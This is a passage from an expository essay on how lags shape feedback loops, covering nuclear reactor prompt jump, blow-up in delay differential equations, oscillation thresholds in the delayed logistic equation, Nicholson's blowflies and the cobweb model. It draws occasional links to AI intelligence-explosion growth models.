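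The fast loop also affects the power below the threshold. If an operator suddenly raises the reactivity of a critical reactor from 0 to 0.001, the power jumps by about 18 percent within a tenth of a second, then settles into its 55-second period. Garland calls this the prompt jump and shows that it multiplies the power by β/(β − ρ). Each delayed neutron starts a chain of prompt neutrons that eventually dies out, much as each seedling starts a patch. In the critical reactor, a chain contains about 154 neutrons on average, and the extra reactivity raises this to about 182 almost at once. The number of new chains started each second rises more slowly because it depends on precursors that formed earlier.

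The same sum describes a shut-down reactor that contains a neutron source. In an example from DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, R is 0.6 and the source adds 100 neutrons per generation, so the neutron level rises to 250 and stays there. At R = 0.986, the same source would hold it at about 7,100. A fast loop with a return below 1 can therefore multiply what the slow loop supplies many times over, even though it cannot grow by itself.

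### How far the reactor is a guide

The growth condition assumes that returns and lags stay fixed and that units from different routes are interchangeable. A reactor nearly meets both assumptions. Delayed neutrons start with less energy than prompt ones, but DOE estimates that in a commercial pressurised-water reactor this reduces their effective share by only about 3 percent. The delayed share also falls as the fuel burns, because plutonium-239, which has a delayed share of only about 0.2 percent, builds up as uranium-235 is used. In a light-water reactor, the average share can fall from 0.70 to 0.55 percent. This brings prompt criticality closer, but the change is gradual and engineers can allow for it.

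There are no comparable tables of returns for loops in technology, and both R and T can change as the loops run. In AI development, software has the shortest lags and chip production probably the longest, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Ord, in his Forethought paper, expects the very shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly. An AI agent might rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI better at research. The return on such a loop could start above 1 and soon fall below it, after which growth would again depend on slower loops.

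Loops in technology can also change one another. Better design software might help a manufacturer build its next factory sooner, which would shorten the slow loop. Or the software might be of little use until the factory has new machines, and the fast loop's return would fall until the slow loop supplied them. Adding up the two loops' separate contributions would miss both effects.

The prompt jump is a reason for caution even when the returns are stable, because a fast loop that cannot sustain growth alone can still produce a rapid rise. It takes time to distinguish such a loop from one that can sustain growth. The average unit in a chain arrives four cycles after the first when the return is 0.8, but 99 cycles after when the return is 0.99. At the higher return, an observer might have to wait hundreds of fast cycles to see the rise level off.

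## Whether a lag stops growth from running to infinity

A lag slows growth when the rate of change is proportional to size, but it leaves the growth exponential. A loop whose returns rise with size is another matter. Without a lag, x′ = a·xᵖ reaches infinity at a finite date whenever the returns exponent p is above 1. To see what a lag does to this equation, set a to 1 and let the rate of change depend on an earlier value:

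x′(t) = x(t − T)ᵖ

In the examples below, x stays at 1 throughout the history, which ends at time 0.

### How the effect depends on the returns exponent

The loop acts on a past value of x, so a lag matters only to the extent that x grows during it. The lag's long-run effect therefore depends on whether x's proportional growth rate falls, stays constant or rises as x gets larger.

When p is below 1, the lag's proportional effect on x fades towards zero. With p at 1/2 and T at 1, x reaches 77 percent of its lag-free value by time 10, 93 percent by time 100 and 99 percent by time 1,000. The lagged curve never catches up. It is about 1.5 time units behind at time 10 and about 6 behind at time 1,000, but by then x grows only about 1 percent in six time units.

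When p is 1, the growth rate settles at a constant fraction of its lag-free value, as in the orchard. The shortfall compounds, so when T is 1, x at time 10 is about 1.5 percent of what it would be without the lag.

When p is above 1, the proportional growth rate keeps rising, and so does the amount by which x grows during each lag. The loop therefore falls further behind x over time, which changes the kind of growth.

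### Why every value stays finite

Take p = 2 and T = 0.5. Without a lag, x is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. With the lag, the method of steps gives the solution one interval at a time:

- Between time 0 and time 0.5, the past value is always 1. So x′ = 1, and x rises to 1.5.
- Between time 0.5 and time 1, the past value is 1 + (t − 0.5), or t + 0.5. So x′ = (t + 0.5)², and x rises to about 2.29.

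The same reasoning applies to every later interval. If M is the highest value x has reached by the start of an interval, the rate of change during that interval cannot exceed Mᵖ. By the end of the interval, x is at most M + T·Mᵖ, which may be very large but is finite. Any date is a finite number of intervals away, so x is finite on every date.

This argument works for any continuous rule, not only powers of x, as long as x affects its own growth only through the lag. It covers even x′(t) = e^(x(t − T)). It also works for a varying lag that never falls below some positive length m, using intervals of length m.

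Growth in the example is still super-exponential. x rises from 2.29 at time 1 to 8.7 at time 2, 164 at time 3 and more than 700,000 at time 4. In the long run, the logarithm of x grows by a factor of about p over each lag, so with p = 2 the number of digits roughly doubles every half unit of time. This growth is approximately doubly exponential, like that of x′ = x·ln x without a lag. In his Forethought paper, Toby Ord points out that without a lag, only a narrow range of formulas produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. With a fixed lag or a fixed cycle time, every super-exponential loop grows this way.

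With a shorter lag, such as T = 0.01 instead of 0.5, the lag-free equation is a good approximation at first. At x = 10, it gives a doubling time of 0.05, which is five lags. At x = 100, it gives 0.005, or half a lag, and by then it is badly wrong. Growth can therefore follow a hyperbola over a large range of sizes before the lag has much effect.

### Cycles that get shorter

A loop's lag might also shrink as x grows, and if it can reach zero, the proof above no longer works. Suppose p is still 2 but the lag at time t is 4 − t, the time left until time 4. Then x = 4/(4 − t) solves the equation, if the history follows the same curve, and it becomes infinite at time 4. The past value is always half the present one because the lag shortens as fast as the doubling time does.

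Ord works out exactly how fast the shortening has to be for a loop that moves in steps. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle, and let x increase by some finite amount at the end of each one. His Singularity Theorem states that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The cycle times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The increases in x add up to infinity.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so x has had finitely many finite increases and is still finite. If the increases have a finite total, x can never exceed its starting value plus that total, however many cycles there are. If the cycle times have a finite total and the increases add up to infinity, x passes any given level after finitely many cycles. Those cycles end before the date when the total cycle time has elapsed, so x passes every level before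 that date.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two loops to show how sharp the division is. In the first, the nth cycle takes time 1/n and multiplies x by 2ˣ. In the second, the nth cycle takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds 1/n to x. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so the first loop's cycles take unlimited time and x never becomes infinite. In the second loop, the same sum makes x grow without limit, and all the cycles finish by about time 100.6, when x becomes infinite.

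An observer could not tell these two sets of cycle times apart. The first million cycles take 14.4 units of time in one loop and 13.5 in the other, and in that time the loop heading for infinity adds only about 14 to x. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the formula. Rising growth rates are also weak evidence of singular growth. If a quantity grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but finite on every date.

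In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff tried to date future milestones in AI. His model is an early example of shrinking cycles. As Ord retells it, computers double in speed every two years until AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling then also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

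Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 1.5 months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce anything new. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before, and end after 46.5 months. The sixth also takes 1.5 months, so at the end of year four computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Eight more doublings in the next year make them another 256 times as fast. Growth has become exponential, though it is still very fast.

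The two versions are identical until six weeks before the infinite date. The length of the floor hardly affects when the rapid phase arrives, but it determines how fast growth is afterwards. If the floor were half as long, speed would be 128 times its starting level at the end of year four instead of 64 times, and it would rise about 65,000-fold in the following year instead of 256-fold.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the doublings are not essential. According to Ord, he considered machines in which each generation designs the next, and a faster generation needs proportionally less time to do so. He looked at how much faster than the first the nth generation must be for growth to reach infinity in a finite time. If it is n times as fast, the design times shrink as 1/n and growth is not singular. With a first generation that takes two years, the hundredth would be finished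 after about 10 years and the thousandth after about 15. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the design times of all generations add up to only 3.3 years. The threshold for singular growth is a speed-up of roughly n·ln n·ln(ln n)…, with the product continuing through further logarithms. A speed-up of n·ln n is therefore slightly too small, while n·(ln n)² is large enough.

Ord doesn't think that real cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he expects each kind of loop to have some step that takes a minimum amount of time. He also notes that Moore's Law, the long-running trend that Solomonoff's model extends, has needed ever more labour and money to sustain. A minimum cycle time seems very likely for any loop that includes physical work. Its length depends on the particular process, and the theorem doesn't determine it.

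### When some of the feedback arrives at once

In the theorem's loop, every effect comes at the end of a cycle. If the lag varies, a few effects may come almost immediately, like the quickest orders in the warehouse. Yu Ichida, a mathematician at Meiji University, has shown that this can make growth run to infinity again.

Ichida (2026), in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, studies an exponentially distributed lag. "Blow-up" is the usual mathematical term for reaching infinity at a finite date. If T is the mean lag, a simple version of his equation is

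x′(t) = v(t)ᵖ, where v(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/T)·e^(−s/T)·x(t − s) ds

The rate of change now depends on v, a weighted average of all past values of x in which recent values count for most. An equation with an infinitely long memory looks harder than one with a fixed lag, but it is much easier. Differentiating v gives

v′ = (x − v)/T

so the average always moves towards the present value of x, at a speed set by the mean lag. The whole history is summed up in the single number v, and the problem becomes a pair of ordinary equations in x and v. This step is known as the linear chain trick.

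Ichida proves that x becomes infinite in finite time for every p above 1, every mean lag, and every positive, continuous and bounded history. His proof also holds when the weights add up to any positive number, not just 1.

The following table compares the three versions of the equation for p = 2.

| Time | No lag | Exponential lag with mean 0.5 | Fixed lag of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.57 | 1.5 |
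| 1 | infinite | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| 2 | | 20 | 8.7 |
| 2.66 | | infinite | 45 |
| 4 | | | over 700,000 |

Even a very long average lag does not stop x from becoming infinite. With p = 2 and a mean lag of 100, x becomes infinite at about time 30, when only about a quarter of the effects of an event at time 0 have arrived. If the lag were fixed at 100, x would have reached 31 by then.

A minimum lag does stop growth from running to infinity. If no effect could arrive in less than 0.001 units of time, the earlier proof would apply with intervals of that length, and x would stay finite on every date. The average lag has no bearing on this. In practice, such a short minimum would change little until x was well into the thousands. Most physical loops probably have some minimum lag, so the exponential lag is an idealisation, though a good one when the minimum is tiny compared with the doubling times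 of interest.

The approach to infinity is also steeper. If t* is the date on which x becomes infinite, Ichida shows that x grows in proportion to

(t* − t)^(−(p + 1)/(p − 1))

compared with (t* − t)^(−1/(p − 1)) when there is no lag. With p = 2, the powers are −3 and −1, so halving the time left multiplies x by eight instead of two.

A rough calculation explains the formula. Close to t*, x is far larger than v, so v′ is about x/T. If x grows as (t* − t)^(−k), then v, which accumulates x, grows as (t* − t)^(−(k − 1)), while x′ grows as (t* − t)^(−(k + 1)). Since x′ = vᵖ, the exponents on both sides must match, so k + 1 = p·(k − 1), which gives k = (p + 1)/(p − 1).

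The lag delays the date at which x becomes infinite from 1 to 2.66 in the table. While x is rising, the average of its past values is below its present value, so the lagged loop is always weaker than the one without a lag. With the lag, x starts its final climb later and then climbs more abruptly. Ichida describes this steeper approach as an acceleration, which could wrongly suggest that x reaches infinity sooner.

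Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, defines memory-induced blow-up by comparison with the system without its memory term. Removing v from the equation above leaves x′ = 0, so x stays constant. All the growth comes through the memory term, so any blow-up in this equation counts as memory-induced. The term doesn't imply that adding a lag to a loop that otherwise stays finite will make it blow up.

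The same paper proves nearly the opposite. A system that blows up with the exponential lag also blows up without it if the total weight on the past stays fixed, more memory never reduces the rate of change, and some further conditions are met, including that the equation holds for memory of any size. For x′ = vᵖ, Ichida shows that blow-up occurs exactly when p is above 1, the same condition as without the lag. In this equation, an exponential lag therefore delays blow-up but neither causes nor prevents it.

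Many loops have both an immediate and a delayed part, and the shape of the lag then affects whether growth is singular. Ichida considers x′ = xᵐ·vᵖ, where xᵐ is the immediate effect and vᵖ the delayed one, and finds that with an exponential lag, growth is singular exactly when m + p is above 1. With a fixed lag, the delayed factor is already determined at the start of each interval, so only the immediate part can drive growth to infinity, which requires m above 1. With m = 1/2 and p = 1, for example, growth is singular under the exponential lag but not under the fixed one. The fixed-lag condition resembles prompt criticality in a reactor, where prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction.

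Ichida's proofs cover only exponential lags. He suggests his methods might extend to the wider gamma family, most of whose members also have no minimum lag, but leaves that for later work.

### When the restraint is late

So far the lag has been in the reinforcing part of the loop. A lag in a restraining part can create an infinity where there was none. Consider

x′(t) = x(t)²·(1 − x(t − T))

and suppose that x has been 0.5 throughout the history. Without a lag, growth slows as x approaches 1, and x settles there. With a lag of 5, the factor in brackets stays at 0.5 until time 5, because it still reflects the history. Until then x′ is 0.5·x², which gives x = 1/(2 − t/2), and this is infinite at time 4. The restraint would have been strong enough if it had come in time. The earlier proof does not apply, because the reinforcing factor x(t)² acts without any lag.

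In this example the lag has to be fairly long. *Delay-induced blow-up in a limit-cycle oscillation model* (Ishiwata, Ishiwata and Nakata, 2018) presents a system in which any lag, however short, can make growth run to infinity. In this system, one force pushes a point on a plane away from the centre and another pulls it back. Without a lag, the forces balance on a circle of radius 1, and a point that starts anywhere except the exact centre spirals towards this circle and keeps going round it forever.

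Because of the lag, the pull points in the direction that led to the centre from the point's position one lag ago, rather than from its present position. If the point has since moved more than a quarter of the way round the centre, the force pushes it outwards. The force increases steeply with the point's present distance from the centre, so the further out the point moves, the harder it is pushed. Ishiwata and colleagues prove that for every lag above zero, some histories send the point to infinity in finite time.

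Those histories have to start far enough out. In their simulations with a lag of 0.2, a history of size 2 settled into a regular orbit and one of size 3 blew up. With a lag of 0.01, both outcomes appeared among histories of sizes between 13.7 and 13.9. A shorter lag thus leaves a larger safe region, but histories outside it can still blow up, however short the lag. In a later paper, Ichida credits Eremin, Ishiwata, Ishiwata and Nakata with what he believes is the first proof that a lag can be the essential cause of a blow-up.

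Ezzinbi and Jazar compared equations with and without a constant lag in 2006. Ichida summarises their work as showing how delayed terms induce or suppress blow-up. According to Ishiwata and colleagues, however, Ezzinbi and Jazar's conditions for blow-up assume that the lag-free equation also blows up, so the lag is not the cause.

A lag can also change the form of a singularity. In another example from Ichida, the lag-free equation is x′ = 1/(1 − x). If x starts below 1, it reaches 1 at a finite date with an infinite slope, and the equation breaks down. If the average v replaces x on the right-hand side, x passes 1 and goes to infinity at a finite date t*. It grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 1/(t* − t), so it would stay modest almost until t*. For x to double, the time left might have to shrink from a thousandth of a unit to a trillionth.

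### What infinity means for a real process

Ord compares the infinite value in a growth model to the singularities of physics, which are a useful sign that some effect missing from the equation must take over before the value becomes infinite. The missing effect is often a ceiling, which he represents with a braking term that starts out negligible and grows with x until it cancels the reinforcement. For AI, he lists possible ceilings at very different heights, from the limits of intelligence itself down to those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and growth could stop at any of them.

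Some quantities can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening, however. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a machine runs before it goes wrong. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable on some date, this measure goes to infinity on that date, while the percentage of tasks done correctly only reaches 100. Such an infinity depends on the choice of measure. But taking a quantity's logarithm never removes an infinity, because ln x grows without limit whenever x does. Taking the logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, and it can change the returns exponent or make the power law stop fitting. Whether growth is singular therefore depends less on the choice of measure than whether it is exponential.

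A ceiling on x narrows the difference between singular growth and very fast finite growth. Suppose the three versions of the equation in the table hold until x reaches a million. The version without a lag gets there at time 1, the version with the exponential lag at about 2.65, and the version with the fixed lag at about 4. The lag therefore changes the arrival time by a factor of up to four, but it has a much larger effect on how long the last stage takes. Growing from a thousand to a million takes 0.001 units of time without a lag, about 0.14 with the exponential lag, and about 0.7 with the fixed lag. If the unit were a year, someone who wanted to intervene during that stage would have about nine hours in the first case, seven weeks in the second, and eight months in the third.

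## Why late limits cause oscillation and late reinforcement usually does not

In the last section's example, a late restraint failed to stop growth. More often, a late limit stops growth only after the quantity has overshot. The quantity then falls back too far and rises again. Whether these swings die out depends on how strongly the limit acts and how late it is.

### Two thresholds for a late limit

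Suppose a reservoir supplies a town at a steady rate and refills through a canal. When the water is above its mark, a float partly closes the gate at the head of the canal, and when the water is below the mark, the float opens it further. Water takes T hours to travel down the canal, so the present inflow reflects the level T hours ago. If x is the height of the water above the mark, then

x′(t) = −a·x(t − T)

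This is the orchard equation with a minus sign. If a is 0.5 per hour, then after the lag each centimetre above the mark lowers the level by half a centimetre an hour. Without a lag, any deviation would halve every 83 minutes.

To see whether the level can still return smoothly, suppose that x shrinks as e^(−st). Substituting this into the equation gives

s·e^(−sT) = a

As s increases from zero, the left side rises to a maximum of 1/(eT) at s = 1/T, then falls towards zero. A smooth return is therefore possible only if aT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. For the reservoir, the lag can be no more than 44 minutes.

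Below this threshold, the lag speeds up the return. With a lag of 36 minutes, the deviation halves every 51 minutes instead of every 83. The gate is responding to an earlier, larger deviation, so it pushes harder than the present level requires.

With a longer lag, that excess push carries the water past the mark, and the level oscillates. To find out when the oscillation stops dying away, try a steady swing, x = cos(ωt). The equation becomes

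ω·sin(ωt) = a·cos(ωt)·cos(ωT) + a·sin(ωt)·sin(ωT)

The two sides can match at every moment only if cos(ωT) is 0 and a·sin(ωT) equals ω. The shortest lag that allows this has ωT = π/2 and ω = a, so aT = π/2, or about 1.57. Each full swing then takes 2π/ω, or four times the lag. The water's highest level produces the strongest downward push, but that push arrives a quarter of a cycle later, when the water is passing the mark on its way down.

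The reservoir reaches this second threshold at a lag of 3.1 hours. At two hours, each swing is 22 percent as large as the one before, and the level soon settles. At four hours, each swing is 1.9 times as large as the one before, until the gate alternates between fully open and fully closed.

### Why late reinforcement behaves differently

Changing the minus sign back to a plus gives the reinforcing loop x′(t) = a·x(t − T), whose oscillations, as noted earlier, always grow more slowly than its trend. The shortest lag that allows a steady swing has ωT = 3π/2. Since ω = a for a steady swing, swings die away if aT is below 3π/2, or about 4.7, and can grow if it is above.

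To see why the trend always outpaces them, write an oscillating solution as e^(λt), where λ is a complex number with real part μ. Then λ = a·e^(−λT), and taking the absolute value of both sides gives

|λ| = a·e^(−μT)

An oscillation's complex growth rate has real part μ and absolute value a·e^(−μT). The absolute value of a non-real number is larger than its real part, so μ is less than a·e^(−μT). The trend's growth rate, r, equals a·e^(−rT). If μ were r or higher, a·e^(−μT) would be at most r, and μ could not be less than it. So μ is below r, and the oscillation shrinks relative to the trend.

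In the orchard with the five-year lag, uneven past planting produces waves that each last about seven years. Relative to the trend, they shrink to about an eighth of their size every five years. Even at aT = 3π/2, where the waves no longer shrink in absolute terms, the trend grows 3.6-fold during each lag and soon dwarfs them.

The two kinds of loop differ because a late limit can act against a deviation that has already disappeared. If the reservoir was too full four hours ago, reduced inflow lowers the water level now, even if the level is already too low. In the orchard, a past surplus of trees adds to a number that is still growing.

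### Loops with several stages

Exponential growth cannot last in a real system, so the comparison also needs equations with limits. *A dichotomy for a class of cyclic delay systems* (Enciso, 2018) studies rings in which each quantity affects the next and the last affects the first after a lag. A well-known example is the repressilator, an artificial ring of three genes in which each gene suppresses the next. Raising the activity of the first gene lowers that of the second, which raises that of the third, which lowers that of the first, so the ring has negative feedback. With two or four suppressing genes, the feedback would be positive.

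Enciso's theorem concerns negative feedback around a ring of quantities. Each quantity must decay at a constant proportional rate, and its response to the previous quantity must either always rise or always fall as that quantity increases. The combined response around the ring must be bounded above and below. Each nonlinear response must have either a standard form from enzyme chemistry, which levels off at high inputs, or a negative Schwarzian derivative, a technical condition that restricts how the curve bends.

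Now imagine that the lag is so long that everything else settles before the next signal arrives. A level u at the start of the ring then produces a new level g(u) after one trip around it. Enciso proves that exactly one of two things is true:

- Repeating the step from u to g(u) always leads to the same resting level. The full system then settles at a single equilibrium, whatever the lag.
- The repeated steps can alternate forever between two levels. The full system then has periodic solutions at some values of the lag.

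The slope of g at its resting level determines whether a small deviation comes back larger after one trip around the loop. If it does, the system oscillates; otherwise, it settles. Enciso simulates a ring of three quantities with a lag of 80 time units. When one of the decay rates is 0.11, a small deviation comes back 0.91 times as large and the system settles. When that rate is 0.09, the factor is 1.11 and the system oscillates.

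Without the lag, such a ring of three could have a factor of nearly 8 and still settle after a small disturbance. The lag therefore makes many rings oscillate that would otherwise settle, but only if their feedback is already strong enough. *The Strong Unstable Manifold and Periodic Solutions in Differential Delay Equations* (Ivanov and Lani-Wayda, 2024) shows that, for a similar class of rings with negative feedback, some solutions spiral out towards a periodic orbit if the equilibrium is unstable.

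A separate theorem in Enciso's paper covers positive feedback. If every response is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, the combined response is bounded, and the equilibria can be listed one by one, then almost every solution settles at an equilibrium, whatever the lag. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, but roughly, a starting history chosen at random would lead to an equilibrium.

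It may be hard to tell whether an oscillation will last. In *A Remark on Monotone I/O Systems*, Sontag describes loops with very long lags in which a quantity swings back and forth between two values, and the swings shrink very slowly. In a short experiment with imprecise measurements, these swings could look just like a permanent cycle.

### Cycles in reinforcing loops

The exceptions to Enciso's second theorem include cycles. The microphone and loudspeaker show how they can arise. After a single clap, the loop carries a pulse of sound followed by silence, and each trip repeats the pattern. If the return is 1 and nothing blurs the sound, the volume rises and falls forever, even though all the feedback is positive.

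In most loops, something blurs the pattern. Krisztin and Vas (2014), in *The Unstable Set of a Periodic Orbit for Delayed Positive Feedback*, study an equation in which x decays steadily while a reinforcing response to its past value pushes it up or down. They choose a response shaped almost like a staircase, which gives the system three stable resting levels separated by two unstable ones. The system also has two large cycles that swing past both unstable levels.

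Both cycles are unstable, so a system that starts exactly on one stays there, but a small disturbance can send it away. A system that leaves the wider cycle ends up at the highest or lowest resting level. One that leaves the narrower cycle can end up at any of the three resting levels, and a few paths lead to the wider cycle or to smaller cycles around the unstable levels. Krisztin, Walther and Wu had earlier described the structure around an unstable level, including smaller cycles of this kind.

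A system that starts very close to an unstable cycle may follow it for many rounds before moving away. So oscillation in a reinforcing loop can last long enough to matter, and the level where the system eventually settles can depend on tiny differences at the start. But a lasting cycle like those produced by late limits would also need some limiting feedback.

### Growth towards a late limit

Many growing quantities have an immediate reinforcing loop and a late limiting one. A water flea's clutch, for example, depends on how much food there was when its eggs were forming. By the time they hatch, other fleas may have eaten that food. As Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, explains, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson represented this lag in 1948 with the equation

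N′(t) = r·N(t)·(1 − N(t − T)/K)

N is the size of the population, K is the size its environment can support, and r is the growth rate when the population is small. Parents still add to growth immediately, but crowding reduces growth only after a delay T.

Near K, a small deviation X approximately follows X′(t) = −r·X(t − T). This is the reservoir's equation with r in place of a, so its thresholds apply:

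- If rT is at most 1/e, N approaches K smoothly.
- If rT is between 1/e and π/2, N overshoots K and the swings die away.
- If rT is above π/2, the swings continue forever.

The growth rate appears in the thresholds because a faster-growing population also responds more strongly to crowding. The population approaches its limit smoothly if the limit's lag is less than about half a doubling time. Permanent cycles begin when the lag exceeds about 2.3 doubling times.

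In the reservoir's equation, swings beyond the second threshold grow without limit, but here they stop growing because N cannot fall below zero, and the system settles into a regular cycle. Hendriks and Mulder (2009), in *Delayed Logistic and Rosenzweig-MacArthur Models with Allometric Parameter Setting Estimate Population Cycles*, give a period of 4 to 5.4 lags for rT between π/2 and 2.5. They also use a formula to estimate the ratio of the highest population in the cycle to the lowest. The table compares its estimates with numerical solutions that the ecologist Robert May published in the 1970s.

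| rT | Lag in doubling times | Peak-to-trough ratio from the formula | Peak-to-trough ratio from numerical solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 1.8 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 2.9 | 21 | 42 |
| 2.5 | 3.6 | 88 | 2,900 |

The formula works well only near the threshold. The swings grow steeply in both columns, but at rT = 2.5 the formula understates the ratio by a factor of more than 30.

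Hendriks and Mulder compared the model with cycles recorded in the laboratory and the wild. The cycles of predatory invertebrates, fish, birds and mammals lasted four to five years on average, whatever the animal's size. The model predicts 4.7 years if the lag is one year, as it might be for animals that breed once a year. Plant-eaters had longer cycles in larger species, and a model of animals and their food supply fitted them better. Observed periods were generally within a factor of two of the predictions, so the data support a link between lags and cycles but do not show which lag is responsible.

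### From small disturbances to large ones

When rT is below π/2, a population does not fall into a permanent cycle, even if it starts far from K. The threshold comes from an approximation that holds only near K, so populations that start far from K needed a separate proof, which took mathematicians more than sixty years to find.

Díaz, Hasík and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian*, recount that Viscount Cherwell, a scientific adviser to Churchill, was looking for a probabilistic argument for the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. His approach led to an equation equivalent to Hutchinson's, with rT equal to ln 2. The number theorist E. M. Wright studied it and proved in 1955 that every positive solution settles if rT is at most 1.5. He believed he could extend his method to 37/24, about 1.54, and perhaps a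 little further, but the calculations became too heavy. He conjectured that the result holds up to π/2.

In 2014, Bánhelyi, Csendes, Krisztin and Neumaier reached 1.5706 with a proof that used 78 days of processor time, leaving a gap of less than 0.0002 below π/2. Van den Berg and Jaquette (2017), in *A proof of Wright's conjecture*, closed the gap by studying the equation close to π/2, where its cycles first appear, and showing that the cycles exist only above π/2.

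*A proof of Jones' conjecture* (2018) shows that for each value of rT above the threshold, there is exactly one cycle in which N stays above K, and then below it, for longer than one lag each time. Earlier results imply that this cycle is stable. Hutchinson's equation therefore has no second cycle of this kind that a large shock might trigger.

Díaz and colleagues extend the bound of 37/24 to a wider class of equations with late limits, but no one has yet proved that π/2 holds for the whole class. They also describe counterexamples by López and Parreño to a similar conjecture about equations in which time moves in steps. In these examples, a system can return to rest after a small disturbance but not after a larger one.

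### When growth speeds up and the limit does not

Because the thresholds depend on rT, faster growth can make a quantity overshoot a limit that it would previously have approached smoothly. The numbers in the next table come from solving Hutchinson's equation with a one-year lag in the limit and N starting far below K.

| Doubling time before crowding (months) | rT | First peak | What happens next |
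|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.35 | none above K | N settles at K |
| 12 | 0.69 | 1.07 times K | small swings that quickly disappear |
| 6 | 1.39 | 1.7 times K | swings that shrink by about 30 percent per cycle |
| 4 | 2.08 | 3.2 times K | permanent swings, with N falling to about 4 percent of K |

The limit is the same in every row. In the last row, N keeps growing for a full year after it passes K because the limit still reflects an earlier time, when N was below K. When the limit later responds to the peak, it drives N far below K.

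An observer who had watched the slower versions might reasonably expect growth to level off smoothly again. The early part of the last row would give little warning, since growth below K looks almost exponential in either case. The danger comes from a lag that hardly mattered at the slower rate.

Several features can prevent the collapse, including a limit that acts partly without delay. Ruan considers a version of the equation with both immediate and delayed crowding, in which N settles whatever the lag if the immediate part is at least as strong as the delayed part. A weaker immediate part still raises the threshold for permanent cycles. If it makes up a quarter of the total, the threshold rises from rT = 1.57 to about 2.7, which would be enough to make the swings in the table's last row die away.

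Where the lag acts also matters. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) notes that Hutchinson did not model the food supply explicitly. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) reports that another derivation of the delayed logistic equation produces a model that cannot sustain oscillations, although a long enough lag makes the population die out. So a lag and a ceiling alone do not guarantee a cycle. A modeller has to establish that the limit responds to the past state of the quantity and that nothing else restrains the quantity sooner.

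### Nicholson's blowflies

The Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept caged populations of sheep blowflies and gave the adults a fixed daily ration of protein, which females need to produce eggs. When there were many adults, most got too little protein and laid few eggs. When there were few, the remaining flies could lay freely, but their offspring took about 15 days to become adults. Over nearly two years, the number of flies rose and fell in a regular cycle of 35 to 40 days.

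Changes in the environment can't easily explain the cycle, because the food supply was steady and there were no predators. But Hutchinson's equation only partly fits the data. According to Ruan, it can reproduce a 40-day cycle if the lag is about nine days, but the flies actually needed 15 days.

In 1980, Gurney and colleagues proposed an equation that separates births from deaths:

N′(t) = P·N(t − T)·e^(−N(t − T)/N₀) − d·N(t)

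Here P is the highest daily egg production per adult, d is the daily death rate, and N₀ is the number of adults at which total egg production is greatest. The lag now delays the arrival of new adults, while deaths depend on the present population. With this equation, the lag estimated from the data is 15 days, as the biology requires.

The equation also explains the two bursts of egg-laying that Nicholson saw in each cycle. Egg production peaks when the population is at N₀, and the population passes through that level once as it grows and again as it shrinks. In between, it is too crowded to breed well.

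With values Ruan uses in a simulation, P = 8 and d = 0.175 per day, cycles would begin once the lag exceeded about four days, and the real lag is much longer. According to Ruan, higher birth or death rates make the swings larger and eventually irregular.

The agreement is stronger evidence than the period alone, because Gurney and colleagues' equation accounts for a lag that biologists could measure separately. However, this evidence comes from a single caged species. *Periodicity in delayed self-regulation is a predator-prey process* (2025) lists other oscillations that researchers have attributed to delayed self-regulation, including those in blood cell counts, ocean temperatures and the genes that divide an embryo into segments. Other causes can be much harder to exclude in such systems.

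A fall can also become permanent if a population needs a minimum size to recover. Benedek and Krisztin (2025), in *Connecting orbits for delay differential equations with unimodal feedback*, study equations in which the delayed response reinforces growth at low densities but drops sharply at high ones. In their main example, animals take time to mature and breed poorly when scarce, and the population dies out below a critical density.

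Suppose a population starts just above this density. It grows until crowding nearly stops reproduction, but young from less crowded times keep arriving for one more lag. The population then declines, and it keeps declining for about one lag after crowding has eased. If the maximum birth rate is below a certain threshold, the population goes extinct despite its early growth. Above that threshold it survives, in some cases in a stable cycle. A population that starts very near the boundary between the two outcomes can take a long time to reach either.

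### Capacity that takes time to build

Economies have late limits too, because producers often decide how much to make long before they can sell it. In the cobweb model, farmers plant according to this year's price and sell the crop next year. Suppose farmers grow s more tonnes for each pound the price rises, and buyers take d more tonnes for each pound it falls. If this year's price is p pounds above normal, next year's crop will be s·p tonnes larger than normal. To sell it, farmers must accept a price (s/d)·p pounds below normal.

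Each year, then, the deviation changes sign and is multiplied by s/d, so the price settles if s is less than d. With s/d at 0.8, a price £10 above normal is followed by one £8 below, then one £6.40 above. With s/d at 1.25, a price £10 above normal is followed by one £12.50 below, then one £15.60 above. Like the slope in Enciso's theorem, s/d determines whether a deviation is larger after one trip around the loop.

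If farmers learn from experience to expect the price to move halfway back to normal by the next harvest, they respond only half as strongly, and the swings die out as long as s is less than 2d. In the cobweb model, cycles therefore persist only if farmers keep relying heavily on current prices after those prices have repeatedly proved to be poor forecasts.

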